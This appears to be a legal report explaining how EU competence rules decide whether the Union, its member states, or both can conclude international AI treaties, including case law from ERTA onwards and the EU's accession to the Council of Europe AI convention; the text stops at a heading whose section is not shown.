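# Mixed Competence and the EU's Capacity to Make and Verify International AI Commitments

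## Who in the European Union can make a promise to other countries?

The European Union (EU) is an organisation of 27 European states that make part of their law in common. It has a parliament, a court and a large body of legislation, including the AI Act of 2024, its general law on artificial intelligence. Unlike a state, it has no army or spy agency, and it may act only on subjects that its members have entrusted to it. Only part of AI policy falls within those subjects. The EU regulates the market for AI systems, while national security and most of defence stay with the individual states. A government elsewhere that wants a binding AI commitment from all the member states may therefore need only the EU's signature or, depending on the subject, the signatures of all 27 states as well.

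The European Commission is the Union's executive; it drafts laws and negotiates most treaties. The Council of the EU, usually called "the Council", consists of one minister from each government and takes the decisions that bind the Union abroad. Citizens elect the European Parliament, which shares law-making with the Council. The Court of Justice rules on disputes over what the Union's treaties permit. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the Union. It hosted the talks that produced the AI convention discussed below.

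### Powers the states have handed over

The basic rules are in two treaties of equal legal rank. Article 5 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* (TEU) sets out the principle of conferral, under which the Union has only the powers its members gave it and they keep the rest. Article 47 gives the Union legal personality, so it can hold rights and obligations in its own name, as a company or a state can. The second treaty, the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (TFEU; EUR-Lex, 2016), sorts the Union's powers by subject.

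The EU treaties use "competence" to mean the legal power to act on a subject. Where the Union has exclusive competence, only it may legislate or conclude treaties, unless it empowers the member states to do so. Article 3 TFEU lists five such subjects: the customs union, competition rules for the internal market, monetary policy for the euro countries, the conservation of marine life under the fisheries policy, and the common commercial policy, which covers trade with the rest of the world.

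Most other subjects are shared. The states may act as far as the Union has not done so, and if the Union withdraws its rules, the power returns to them. The shared subjects listed in Article 4 TFEU include the internal market, consumer protection, transport, energy, and the "area of freedom, security and justice", which covers policing, borders and criminal law. Research is also shared, but Union research programmes never prevent the states from running their own. France could therefore promise a foreign partner money for joint work on AI safety, and the Commission could promise the same partner more from the Union's budget.

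Under Article 216 TFEU the Union may conclude a treaty in four situations:

- the Union's founding treaties provide for it;
- the agreement is necessary to reach one of their objectives within the Union's policies;
- a binding Union act provides for it;
- the agreement is likely to affect "common rules", meaning EU legislation already in force, or to alter their scope.

An agreement that the Union concludes binds its institutions and all its member states. The Union has concluded more than 1,000 such agreements, and they rank above regulations and directives, according to the Council of the EU's *International agreements and the role of the Council*. The AI Act is a regulation, so it would have to comply with any AI treaty the Union concluded.

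Article 3(2) TFEU is very important for AI. Even where the Union shares competence over a subject with its members internally, it can have exclusive competence to make a treaty on that subject if the treaty might affect common rules. The more the Union legislates internally, the fewer treaties its members can make on their own. The Court of Justice has developed a test for how much a treaty must overlap with common rules before the Union's competence becomes exclusive.

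### One signature or twenty-eight

In an EU-only agreement, the Union is a party and its member states are not. One example is the Council of Europe's AI convention, which commits its parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law wherever AI is developed or used. The Council of the EU reasoned in *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) that the convention largely coincides with the AI Act, that the Union's competence is therefore exclusive, and that "only the Union should become a party". France and Poland have not joined the convention themselves, but EU law requires them to observe it.

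A mixed agreement has both the Union and its member states as parties, usually because it covers some powers held by the Union and others held by the member states. The air transport agreement with Canada is an example. The Council of the EU's *Draft Decision by the Council and the Representatives of the Governments* (2017), a July 2007 paper that the Council declassified ten years later, was to authorise the Commission to open the talks. It was drafted as a joint decision of the Council, as a Union institution, and the representatives of the national governments "meeting within the Council". The same ministers acted in both roles, for the Union and for their own governments. The resulting 2009 agreement named both the European Community, the Union's legal predecessor, and its member states as parties on the European side.

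For the outside partner, the practical difference is in how the agreement is ratified, or made binding. The Union can ratify an EU-only agreement by itself in a single act. Each member state must also ratify a mixed agreement under its own constitution, which in many countries requires a vote in parliament.

### From recommendation to ratification

According to *Navigating Art. 218 TFEU*, a scholarly article, Article 216 TFEU defines what the Union may agree to, and Article 218 sets out how. Trade agreements and some monetary agreements have special rules, but all others follow the Article 218 procedure, including the AI convention.

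1. **Recommendation.** The Commission recommends that the Council open negotiations. If the agreement wholly or mainly concerns foreign and security policy, the recommendation comes from the High Representative, who is in effect the Union's foreign minister. The member states do not vote at this point.
2. **Mandate.** The Council authorises the talks and names the negotiator, by qualified majority. It can attach directives, and it can appoint a special committee that the negotiator must consult along the way.
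3. **Negotiation.** The negotiator, normally the Commission, bargains with the other side. Nobody votes, but the Parliament has a right to full and immediate information at this and every other stage.
4. **Signing.** The negotiator proposes signature and the Council decides, again by qualified majority. Signing shows an intention to join and does not yet bind the Union to the whole text, although the Council may agree to apply parts of it provisionally. For the AI convention, as EU Monitor records, the Council decided on 28 August 2024 and the Union signed on 5 September.
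5. **Consent.** The Parliament approves or rejects the text by a majority of the votes cast. It cannot amend it. The European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2026) records 455 votes in favour on 11 March 2026, with 101 against and 74 abstentions.
6. **Conclusion.** The Council takes a second decision, by qualified majority, that commits the Union. It did so on 21 April 2026, and the Union then delivered its ratification on 15 May at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău, as the Council of Europe (2026) reported.

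From signature to ratification took a little over twenty months, for a text on which the Union needed nobody's ratification but its own.

The Parliament has this veto only over association agreements, accession to the European Convention on Human Rights, agreements that create institutions for cooperation or cost the Union a lot of money, and agreements in fields where it legislates jointly with the Council or where a special procedure requires its consent. The Parliament and the Council adopted the AI Act jointly, so a treaty on the same ground needs the Parliament's consent. For other agreements the Parliament only gives an opinion, and if it misses the Council's deadline, the Council may go ahead without one.

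A member state, the Parliament, the Council or the Commission can also ask the Court of Justice whether a planned agreement is compatible with the Union's treaties. If the Court finds that it is not, the agreement cannot enter into force unless the parties amend it or the Union revises its treaties. The Court can therefore block a text that a foreign government has already settled with the Commission.

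### Counting the votes

A qualified majority requires votes in favour from at least 55% of the member states, which means at least 15 of the 27. Those states must also contain at least 65% of the Union's population. *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025) sets that population at 452,162,974 for votes in 2026, so the threshold is 293,905,933 people. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against (Council of the EU, *Qualified majority*).

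A minority that blocks a proposal on population must include at least four states. Germany, France and Italy have 46.8% of the EU's population, so the other 24 states cannot reach 65% without them, but the proposal still passes if only those three vote no. If Malta, with its 574,250 people, joins them, the proposal fails. Small states can also block by number. The thirteen smallest have under 10% of the population, but without them only fourteen states remain, which is too few to pass a proposal. No single government can veto an ordinary AI treaty, and one that loses the vote is still bound by the result.

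Read literally, the TFEU would require the votes of five more states to open a negotiation than to sign or conclude an agreement. Article 238 raises the voting threshold to 72% of the states, or 20 of 27, when the Council does not act on a "proposal" from the Commission or the High Representative. Article 218 refers to a "proposal" for signing and conclusion but to "recommendations" for opening talks.

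The EU needs unanimity among its member states for association agreements, certain agreements with candidate countries, accession to the European Convention on Human Rights, and any agreement in a field where internal EU legislation would require unanimity, such as taxation. An AI treaty that included a common tax on computing power would probably give each of the 27 governments a veto.

### Security: a reserve and a separate track

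Two rules limit the Union on security in different ways. The national security reserve in Article 4(2) TEU limits what the Union may do at all. It obliges the Union to respect the states' essential functions, among them law and order, and ends: "national security remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". Casolari (2023) pairs this with Article 346 TFEU, which protects a state's right to withhold information it considers essential to its security and its right to take its own measures on the production of and trade in arms. Of these two rights, the right to withhold information is the more awkward for a commitment that other countries want to verify.

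The AI Act and the Council's decision on the AI convention both follow this boundary. The Act does not cover systems used only for national security, whoever operates them, and the Council told the Commission not to discuss national security at meetings of the convention's parties.

The scope of the national security reserve is contested. According to the Court of Justice, a government cannot escape EU law just by invoking national security. In its 2020 *Privacy International* judgment, the court applied EU privacy law to a British rule that made telecoms companies pass bulk data to the intelligence agencies, because the rule put duties on companies that EU law already regulated. EU law is much less likely to apply when a state's agencies use their own tools. The judgment's reasoning might one day apply to an AI developer that supplies an intelligence agency, though that is an inference from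 a case about phone records.

The common foreign and security policy has separate rules. Under Article 24 TEU, it covers all of foreign policy and every question of the Union's security. The Council and the European Council, which brings together the heads of state and government, decide unanimously. They cannot pass legislation under this policy, and the Court of Justice has almost no jurisdiction over it. Article 37 TEU permits treaties in this area, so an EU agreement on military AI is legally possible. If the agreement fell wholly within this policy, the Parliament would have no vote on it, and the institutions would only need to keep it informed, according to European Sources Online.

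A decision that requires unanimity can still pass if some governments abstain. A government that abstains with a formal declaration under Article 31 TEU need not apply the decision, but it accepts that the decision commits the Union and must not obstruct it. The decision is not adopted if the states making such declarations represent at least a third of the members and a third of the population (nine states with about 151 million people). The Jacques Delors Institute (2026) describes this threshold as a sort of super-qualified majority and argues that it should guide future foreign policy decisions.

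Article 31 also allows majority votes in a few cases, chiefly for carrying out decisions already taken. A government can halt such a vote for "vital and stated reasons of national policy", and none of the exceptions covers military or defence matters. Every member state would have to agree to abolish unanimity entirely. The institute finds that very hard to imagine, and adds that no leading politician has dared to campaign for such a change since the European Constitutional Treaty failed in 2005.

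The track an AI agreement belongs to therefore affects how easily it can be approved. Fifteen governments that represent enough of the EU's population can approve a treaty on market rules, but a single government can block a treaty on military use. Article 40 TEU forbids the institutions to use either track to encroach on the other, so a negotiator cannot avoid a veto by labelling a weapons treaty as a product-safety treaty.

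### The duty to cooperate

The Union and its member states hold separate powers but owe each other a duty of sincere cooperation. Under Article 4(3) TEU they must assist each other, and the states must refrain from anything that could jeopardise the Union's objectives. Article 32 also requires a state to consult the others in the Council or the European Council before it enters into an international commitment that could affect the Union's interests. A government is free to seek its own AI security pact with Washington, but it should consult the other member states first.

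The duty requires the Union and its member states to coordinate, but it does not transfer power between them and is of little help when they disagree on substance. It takes a modest form in the AI convention. The Commission speaks for the Union and will invite each member state to send one representative in the Union's delegation.

### AI subject by subject

The division of powers is least clear in policing. De Verdelhan (2024) remarks on the apparent paradox that states which insisted on keeping national security also gave the Union powers over asylum, borders and criminal justice, close to the core of sovereignty. The Union can therefore restrict how police use AI, though it does not run the police. The division is clearer for chips. Export controls on "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, are trade rules, which the Council adopts by qualified majority, according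 to a Commission text on EU Monitor. However, national authorities grant the licences, and EU law leaves them some room for their own controls. In 2023, the Netherlands used that room to begin requiring licences for exports of some advanced chipmaking machines.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) describes the AI Act as full harmonisation for products, which leaves member states little room to add their own rules. One AI model can fall under several rows of the table. If a company sells a model to a bank, a police force and an intelligence service, the Act governs its use by the bank and the police, with special provisions for the police, while the intelligence service answers to its own government.

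| AI subject | Who holds the power | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Product rules | The Union, in nearly all respects | Internal market: a shared competence that the AI Act has largely used up |
| Model safety | The Union, for models on its market; the Commission's AI Office supervises the general-purpose ones | AI Act; uses exclusively for national security fall outside it |
| Export of chips | The Union makes the main rules; the states license exports and can add some controls | Common commercial policy, an exclusive competence |
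| Policing | Both: the Union can set limits, the states run the forces | Freedom, security and justice, a shared competence; Article 4(2) TEU on law and order |
| Intelligence | The states | National security reserve |
| Weapons | The states; the Union can act with them if no government vetoes it | Article 346 TFEU; foreign and security policy |

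## How is it decided whether an AI treaty belongs to the EU alone?

Whether France and Poland may sign a treaty on model safety depends on Article 3(2) TFEU, the rule that can make the Union's treaty power exclusive even on a shared subject. It applies in three situations:

- a Union law provides for the agreement;
- the Union cannot exercise one of its internal powers without it;
- the agreement "may affect common rules or alter their scope".

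The first situation arises only when legislators write a treaty-making clause into a law, and the AI Act has no general clause of that kind. The second goes back to a 1970s plan to take surplus barges off the Rhine, which needed Switzerland to take part because Swiss boats also used the river. It has seldom mattered since. Whether an AI treaty belongs to the EU alone will therefore almost always depend on the third situation, which is worded loosely enough to cover nearly any AI treaty. The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) has worked out what that wording means in practice, case by case, since 1971.

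### From lorry drivers to foreign judgments

In 1962 five of the European Community's six member states signed a European agreement on the work of crews in international road transport. Too few countries ratified it, and talks on a revised text opened in 1967. In March 1969, while those talks continued, the Community adopted its own regulation on driving and rest periods. A year later the Council decided that the six governments would finish the negotiation and join the agreement as individual states, and the Commission took the Council to court over that decision.

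In *Judgment of the Court of Justice, AETR, Case 22/70* (1971), usually called ERTA after the English initials of the road transport agreement at issue, the European Court of Justice held that once the Community has adopted common rules, its members may not, individually or together, take on obligations to other countries that affect those rules. The founding treaty gave the Community no express power to make transport agreements, but the Court found that a 1969 regulation had given it that power. The member states kept no parallel power, the Court reasoned, because separate deals would undermine the uniform application of Community law.

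The Commission still lost, because much of the negotiating had taken place before the regulation existed, and the Court accepted that announcing a new division of powers to the other countries at that stage might have wrecked the agreement. The six states could therefore conclude it on the Community's behalf. If the Union's AI law changes during an AI negotiation, the result could be a similar compromise.

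EU law on a subject does not always shut the states out of treaties on it, though ERTA taken alone might suggest that it does. The European Court of Justice set the main limit in *Opinion 2/91* (1993), on an International Labour Organization (ILO) convention about chemicals at work. The Community's directives on protecting workers set minimum requirements that states could exceed, and the ILO's constitution likewise allows its members to give workers better protection than a convention requires. A state could therefore apply the stricter rule without breaching the other. The Commission correctly pointed out that it is sometimes hard to tell which of two rules favours workers more, but the Court held that such difficulties could not create an exclusive competence.

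The convention's chapter on labelling led to the opposite conclusion. Since 1967 the Community had adopted detailed rules on classifying, packaging and labelling dangerous substances, and those rules went beyond minimum requirements. The convention did not contradict them, and in some respects it was wider, with a broader definition of chemicals and provisions on transport. But it dealt with an area "already covered to a large extent by Community rules", so the member states could no longer make commitments there outside the Community institutions. The convention as a whole therefore fell within the joint competence of the Community and the member states. Only states can ratify ILO conventions, so the member states had to act for the Community on the labelling part. When ratification came up again many years later, the European Parliament still described that part as largely covered by EU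 law.

The phrase "covered to a large extent" has been the most important part of the test ever since. The European Court of Justice explained its purpose in *Opinion 1/03* (2006), which concerned the new Lugano Convention between the EU and Iceland, Norway and Switzerland. The convention settles which country's courts may hear a civil case and when other countries must recognise the judgment, as a regulation already did within the Union. The Court held that one must consider the nature and content of the EU rules, and how EU law is foreseeably likely to develop, as well as the subjects covered. The aim is to protect the uniform application of those rules and the working of the system they form.

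Rules on jurisdiction form a closely connected system, so a small gap can leave a dispute with two courts or with none. The new Lugano Convention would also have changed how often member states had to accept foreign judgments, according to the European Court of Justice's press release on its opinion, *The European Community has exclusive competence to conclude the new Lugano Convention* (2006). The Court therefore concluded that the Community alone had the competence to conclude the convention.

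Negotiators had tried to avoid this result with a "disconnection clause", under which EU countries go on applying EU law among themselves and use the treaty only with non-EU countries. The Court treated the clause as a possible sign that the treaty did affect EU rules, since the clause would otherwise have little purpose. Germany and Spain therefore could not keep the right to sign a model-safety treaty simply by adding a line that the AI Act prevails between them.

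The journal article *Opinion 1/03, Lugano Convention* (2006) argued that the Court had previously asked, step by step, whether EU law had largely or completely harmonised a field, but now applied a broader test. The broader test favours the Union, because a treaty can disturb the uniform application of EU rules even if it covers only some of the same subjects.

### How a court measures coverage

No fixed percentage of overlap makes an area "largely covered". *European Commission v Council of European Union* (2014), CJEU case C-114/12, demonstrates the method most fully and also concerned a planned Council of Europe convention. The convention was to protect broadcasters' "neighbouring rights", the rights they hold over their broadcasts alongside authors' copyright. In December 2011 the Council and the member states jointly authorised the Commission to negotiate the Union's share and the Council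 presidency to negotiate the states' share, without saying which topics belonged to which. The Commission asked the Court to annul the decision.

The Court first defined the area by the subject of the planned convention, the neighbouring rights of broadcasters. It then gathered the EU rules on that subject from five directives, even though those directives also dealt with other kinds of intellectual property. Next, it went through the planned contents of the convention one by one. The parties disagreed on four of them but agreed on most, such as the right to record, copy or distribute a broadcast and how long protection lasts.

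EU law gave broadcasters a right over wireless retransmission only, and the convention might have extended it to cable and the internet. Poland and the United Kingdom argued that the EU rule set a minimum and left the rest to the states. The Court disagreed because legislators had defined the right's scope precisely, so a treaty that widened it would alter the scope of a common rule. EU law did not protect the signals that travel to a broadcaster before transmission, but one option under discussion was to count them as "broadcasts", which would have widened every EU rule that uses the word. The Court disregarded the last two points, criminal penalties and a right to charge for showing broadcasts in places with free entry, because it found no sign in the preparatory papers that anyone planned such clauses.

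Formally, whoever claims exclusive competence has to prove it. In practice, once the Commission had shown a broad overlap, the burden shifted to the Council, which needed evidence of real plans to go beyond EU law, not just a list of possibilities. As the cable example shows, even evidence of such plans may not be enough if the new clause extends a right or duty that EU law has already defined.

The governments' best argument rested on Protocol 25 to the EU treaties, which provides that when the Union acts in a shared area, it takes over only the elements its act governs, not the whole area. Several governments wanted the same rule to apply to international agreements. The Court answered that the protocol refers only to the article on shared legislative power and does not limit Article 3(2). The Union's exclusive power to conclude international agreements can therefore be somewhat wider than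 its legislation. A member state may still be free to pass a national law on some detail but be barred from making the same commitment in an agreement with Japan.

Governments tried again a few weeks later, in Opinion 1/13, about the 1980 Hague Convention on returning abducted children. When a new country joins that convention, it takes effect only with those existing members that accept the newcomer. An EU regulation already governed abductions between member states, and the Commission thought that accepting newcomers had become a matter for the Union alone. Member states had lodged more than 300 such acceptances themselves between August 2004 and December 2011. According to the CJEU, nineteen governments and the Council opposed the Commission, while the European Parliament and the Italian government supported it. The opponents pointed out that the words "covered to a large extent" do not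 appear in Article 3(2), which dates from the Lisbon Treaty of 2009. The Court replied that the article repeats the language of ERTA and should still be read in light of the later cases.

The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2016/2313* (2016) records that the Union won, although it cannot join the convention itself and has to act through its members. The Court was concerned about a single abduction involving two member states, only one of which had accepted the outside country concerned. Beaumont, in *Opinion on Child Abduction Judicial Activism by the CJEU*, objects that the Court offered no evidence that accepting a newcomer could affect the EU regulation. The criticism has force, since the Court itself demands a "comprehensive and detailed analysis". It also suggests that a plausible story about inconsistent application may be enough to defeat a government that disputes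 the EU's exclusive competence over an AI treaty.

The hardest cases involve EU laws that leave something in the hands of member states, "but not much", as Solicitors Journal puts it. Copyright law was in this position when the EU wanted to join the Marrakesh Treaty, which requires countries to allow accessible copies of books for blind people. An EU directive allowed each state to make a copyright exception for this purpose but did not require it. In *Opinion Marrakesh Treaty* (2017), also called Opinion 3/15, the CJEU held that states had this choice only within limits set by EU law, and that the treaty would turn the option into a duty. It concluded that EU rules largely covered the area and that the EU therefore had exclusive competence.

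Verellen (2017), in *Opinion 3/15 on the Marrakesh Treaty*, reads the opinion as confirming the exception for minimum rules, so the 1993 chemicals reasoning is still good law. Kübek (2017), in *The Marrakesh Treaty judgment*, notes that the Court reached the same result as its adviser, Advocate General Wahl, but through a much stricter interpretation. In particular, it refused to treat the treaty as trade policy just because accessible books would cross borders. By the same logic, an AI safety treaty would not be a trade agreement just because companies sell models abroad.

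### When the Union may join alone without having to

A treaty that fails the Article 3(2) test can still be within the Union's powers if it covers an area where the Union could legislate but has done little. Competence is then shared, and lawyers have disagreed for decades about whether the Union may conclude such a treaty alone. If it may, a mixed agreement is optional, and the Council's vote decides whether the member states also sign.

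Under the older view, member states had to take part in any agreement on a subject of shared competence. In the chemicals opinion, the European Court of Justice stated that the Community and its members must act jointly in negotiating such an agreement and in carrying it out. The Court seemed to take the same view in its May 2017 opinion on the Union's trade deal with Singapore.

Seven months later, in *Germany v Council* (C-600/14), the Court gave a different account. Germany had objected to positions that the Council adopted for the Union on changes to an international rail convention, arguing that the Union had no power over some of the changes because it had never legislated on them. The Court held that the Union can make a treaty where it has no internal rules if the treaty is necessary for one of its objectives. It then explained that in its Singapore opinion it had merely acknowledged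 that the Council lacked the majority needed for the Union to use its shared power alone.

The Court of Justice decided the Antarctic cases (C-626/15 and C-659/16) in November 2018. The Commission wanted to send a paper on a marine reserve in the Weddell Sea to the international body that manages Antarctic marine life, in the Union's name only. The Council insisted on sending it for the Union and the member states together. The Court classed the matter as environmental protection, a shared competence, and repeated that the Union can act alone on shared subjects if the Council has the required majority. Here the Union could not act alone, because it had joined that body through its members' place in the Antarctic treaty system, and excluding them would have interfered with rights and duties that international law gives to states.

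On one reading of these judgments, mixity on a shared subject is a political choice. The TFEU allows both levels to act but does not require them to act together, and the Court has now twice tied the question to votes in the Council. Practice offers some support for this reading. Agreements with Kosovo's neighbours covered similar subjects and were mixed, but the Union concluded its 2015 association agreement with Kosovo without the member states, largely because five of them do not recognise Kosovo.

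Others read the judgments more narrowly. The remark in the German case explained an earlier opinion and was hardly needed to decide the railway dispute, and the Court has never expressly withdrawn its 1993 statement about joint action. Supporters of this reading can also argue from conferral that if a majority of governments can have the Union conclude a treaty alone, national parliaments lose their vote on a subject their countries never fully handed over. They can also point to the Antarctic case, where the law required the member states to take part.

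For subjects that really are shared, the first reading describes current law better. The Antarctic exception rests on the rules of one international regime, and a new AI treaty could let the Union join from the start. But ministers make the choice, and their own governments would be giving up a seat. In its decision on the AI convention, the Council of the EU wrote that the division of powers in any future AI agreement needs a fresh assessment, and that it is "of the utmost importance" that the states keep a direct and active role. A Council that holds this view will not often vote for an EU-only agreement when the law makes one optional.

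### What the AI Act covers and leaves out

For an AI treaty, the most important common rules are those in the AI Act, which covers placing AI systems on the market, putting them into service and using them. It bans a few practices, sets requirements for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and requires transparency about AI-generated content. It also puts duties on companies that supply general-purpose models, the large models that can perform many different tasks. The Parliament proposed this last group of rules in June 2023, as Presno Linera and Meuwese (2025) recount in *Regulating AI from Europe*; the Commission's 2021 draft did not include them. The date matters under Article 3(2) because a treaty on large models would have overlapped with almost no common rules in 2021, but with a whole chapter of them three years later.

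The European Commission speaks of full harmonisation, while the Council of the EU more cautiously calls the rules "generally based on full harmonisation". The Act lets member states keep or adopt laws that protect workers better when employers use AI, and restrict remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition by police, more tightly than the Act does. Because these provisions work as minimums, an ILO convention on AI in the workplace could leave the member states with treaty power, much as the rules on protecting workers did in the chemicals case.

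Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and systems and models developed solely for scientific research. It also excludes research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions.

The AI Act excludes national security and research for different reasons, and the difference affects treaties. Legislators left out national security because Article 4(2) TEU keeps it with the states, so the Act cannot become a source of treaty power there. They left out research because they did not want to burden it. Research policy is a shared competence, and the Union could probably regulate the training of commercial models as part of the internal market. A treaty on such training would therefore cover a subject that the Union may regulate but has so far chosen not to.

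A treaty's definitions can also affect whether it belongs to the EU alone. The Act's definition of an AI system follows the one used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. If a treaty defined AI more broadly and required Europeans to apply that definition to the same duties, it would extend the Act's rules to new products. The Court objected to such an extension of EU rules when Poland raised the possibility of a broader definition of "broadcasting organisation".

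### Four clauses put to the test

Suppose that a group of countries drafts an AI treaty with four binding clauses and asks which Europeans can sign it. The likely answers are these:

| Clause | Who can make the promise for Europe | How sure |
|---|---|---|
| Developers publish safety documentation for large models | The Union alone | Fairly sure |
| Companies label AI-generated content | The Union alone | Very sure |
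| Governments limit the use of AI in intelligence work | The member states | Very sure |
| Developers pause certain training runs | Shared: the Union could join alone if the Council agreed | Unsure |

A treaty on labelling AI-generated content is the easiest case, because Article 50 of the AI Act already covers disclosure. It requires providers to mark synthetic images, sound, video and text in a form that machines can detect, and people who publish deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. A government might argue that the treaty only sets a minimum, and that its own stricter labels would satisfy both texts. That argument worked for worker protection in 1993 because the EU rules were also minimums. It failed for chemical labels, which AI labels closely resemble, because the EU rules there went further. Member states can lose the power to sign even if the treaty does not conflict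 with the Act. An exception for labels on political satire, for example, would not preserve that power if EU law already defines how far such exceptions go, as the Marrakesh opinion indicates.

Overlap with the Act is a little harder to show for safety documentation. Under the Act, a company that supplies a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the AI Office and publish a summary of its training data. If the model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above a certain amount of training computation, the company must also evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The clause would make public what the Act mostly sends to regulators, so a state might argue that the Act does not cover publication. The cable example from C-114/12 counters this argument, because legislators decided who receives which documents, and a treaty that gives them to more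 people changes the scope of that rule. The Act's reach is less clear for models that a developer uses internally and never sells. If the clause were aimed mainly at such models, the overlap would shrink and the Commission's case would weaken.

The intelligence clause would not belong to the EU alone, because there are no common rules for it to affect. The Act excludes the subject, and the national security reserve would prevent the Union from filling the gap with market legislation. The member states would have to sign, each for its own intelligence services. The Union could perhaps sign too, through its foreign and security policy, if every government agreed, but its signature could not replace theirs. The answer is less certain for a rule on what private companies may sell to intelligence agencies. Such a rule would be closer to the market, and a Commission lawyer could argue for Union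 power over it.

A pause on training would be the most contested provision. Suppose a treaty barred developers from training models above a fixed amount of computation until independent tests showed that they could control the result. The Commission would argue that the AI Act already regulates such models, since a developer must notify the AI Office within two weeks once its model meets the threshold for systemic risk or once it knows that it will, which can be before training ends. On this argument, a ban on training would alter the scope of rules that legislators deliberately limited to notification, testing and risk reduction. The Court also takes foreseeable legislation into account, so a pending proposal to regulate training would considerably strengthen the Commission's case.

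The states can fairly reply that the Act expressly leaves development before release alone and does not regulate when a developer may train. C-114/12 concerned the extension of an existing right, whereas this treaty would create a new kind of prohibition. If the clause counts as research policy, the states' position is stronger still, because Union action on research never prevents them from acting. On balance, competence looks shared, since the Act's duties for large models begin to apply around release and the pause would apply earlier. The opposite ruling would not be surprising, however. Even if competence is shared, the Union could sign alone if a qualified majority in the Council agreed. Training runs by defence ministries would remain with the states in any event.

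Putting all four clauses into one treaty affects whether the EU can conclude it alone. In 1993 the Court divided the chemicals convention into parts, found that the EU had exclusive competence over one of them, and left the whole to joint competence. In 2014 it treated the broadcasting convention as a single area and found EU competence exclusive, even though EU rules did not cover every part of it. An incidental clause need not change who signs either, because the Union chooses the legal basis for a decision by looking at an agreement's main purpose and disregarding incidental ones, as the European Commission explains. A passing reference to intelligence services in the preamble would therefore make no difference. A binding limit on those services would make the treaty a mixed agreement and require 27 national ratifications, even for the labelling rules that the Union could have promised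 by itself. A partner who wants the labels quickly would do better to put the intelligence clause in a second treaty.

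## Why did the EU join the Council of Europe AI convention without its member states?

According to the Council of the EU, only the Union may conclude the convention under Article 3(2) TFEU, because it covers largely the same subjects as the AI Act. Several governments recorded their objections. Their case would have been much stronger if the treaty had covered intelligence agencies, as the United States wanted, but the Commission had no mandate to negotiate on those.

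### What the convention requires

The treaty is formally a framework convention, which sets out broad principles and leaves governments to decide how to put them into law. A preparatory committee of the Council of Europe proposed this form in December 2020. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Stoyanova, 2025) lists the committee's reasons: detailed duties might be premature, governments would be more willing to sign, and rigid rules could hold back innovation.

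Parties must ensure that activities across the whole life of an AI system are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Their main duties are:

- to uphold principles such as human dignity, equality, privacy, transparency, accountability and reliability;
- to give people whose rights an AI system significantly affects enough information to challenge its decisions, and an authority to complain to;
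- to let people know when they are dealing with a machine;
- to assess risks repeatedly, and to consider whether any uses need a ban or a moratorium;
- to set up independent oversight at home and report on their measures to the Conference of the Parties, the treaty's governing body, within two years of joining.

These duties are loose. A government that considered banning live facial recognition and decided against it would have met its duty on bans. The convention has no fines and no list of high-risk products. Stoyanova stresses that the convention regulates the conduct of states, and companies only through them, whereas the AI Act is a product-safety regime.

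The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. Research on systems that nobody can use yet is exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights. National defence is outside the Council of Europe's remit. The provisions on national security and private companies took much longer to settle, and the division of powers between the EU and its member states affected both.

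### A negotiator without a mandate

The Council of Europe's drafting committee first met in April 2022. On 30 June its parent body, the Committee of Ministers, told it to proceed quickly with a binding treaty, and a draft was due by 15 November 2023. The drafting committee's chair then circulated a "zero draft". At that point the EU's Parliament and Council were still negotiating the proposed AI Act.

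The European Commission asked the Council for permission to negotiate on 18 August 2022. Its *Recommendation for a Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022) already invoked exclusive competence on two grounds. First, EU law on products, services, personal data and discrimination covered much of the field. Second, the Court of Justice also takes account of foreseeable legislation, which the Commission thought included its own proposal for an AI Act. The second ground was sound in principle but weak on the facts, because nobody yet knew what the final Act would exempt.

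The Council of the EU gave the Commission its negotiating mandate on 21 November 2022. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a study based on seven interviews with people close to the process, reports that Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks until then. One of the two sources for this claim is a Commission representative, which makes it more credible than a complaint from a rival delegation would be. Serious negotiation began only in spring 2023, and the delay irritated other delegations.

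Hoxtell attributes the delay to the Commission's wish to keep the convention compatible with the AI Act. The delay also improved the Commission's legal position, whether or not anyone intended that. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, five weeks before the convention opened for signature. Under the original schedule, the Commission might have had to defend exclusive competence based on a bill that had not yet become law.

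Once it had its mandate, the Commission spoke for all the EU states and relied on the duty of sincere cooperation to keep them together. The 46 members of the Council of Europe held the voting rights in the drafting committee, and a majority of them, 27, are EU states.

### Why intelligence agencies stayed outside

The zero draft excluded only national defence, so it would have covered a domestic intelligence agency that used AI to select people for surveillance. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act similarly exempted military purposes but did not mention national security. Member states insisted on a wider exemption, citing the national security reserve in Article 4(2) TEU, and they got it. They sought the same exemption in the convention. Hoxtell reports that the Council gave the Commission no mandate to bring national security into the talks.

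The United States, by contrast, wanted the convention to cover security agencies. Its officials pointed out that any government could eventually apply to join, and they thought such duties would keep out countries such as China that would not accept them. They also argued that democracies that respect human rights should not exempt themselves on security grounds. The usual picture of a strict Europe and a permissive America was reversed mainly because of the EU's division of powers. A state that disliked a security clause could have accepted it in exchange for something it wanted more, but the Commission could not, because power over national security belonged to 27 governments that did not want to share it.

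The US eventually gave way. Article 3 does not require parties to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, with the "understanding" that those activities comply with applicable international law, including human rights obligations, and respect democratic institutions. Hoxtell credits civil society groups with that wording. It is hard to tell how much the EU influenced the outcome, since other governments also opposed the American position and the exemption might have survived without the Commission.

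By exempting national security from the convention, the member states weakened their claim to become parties. Binding limits on intelligence agencies would have made it a mixed agreement, which the EU and its member states join together.

### A compromise on private companies

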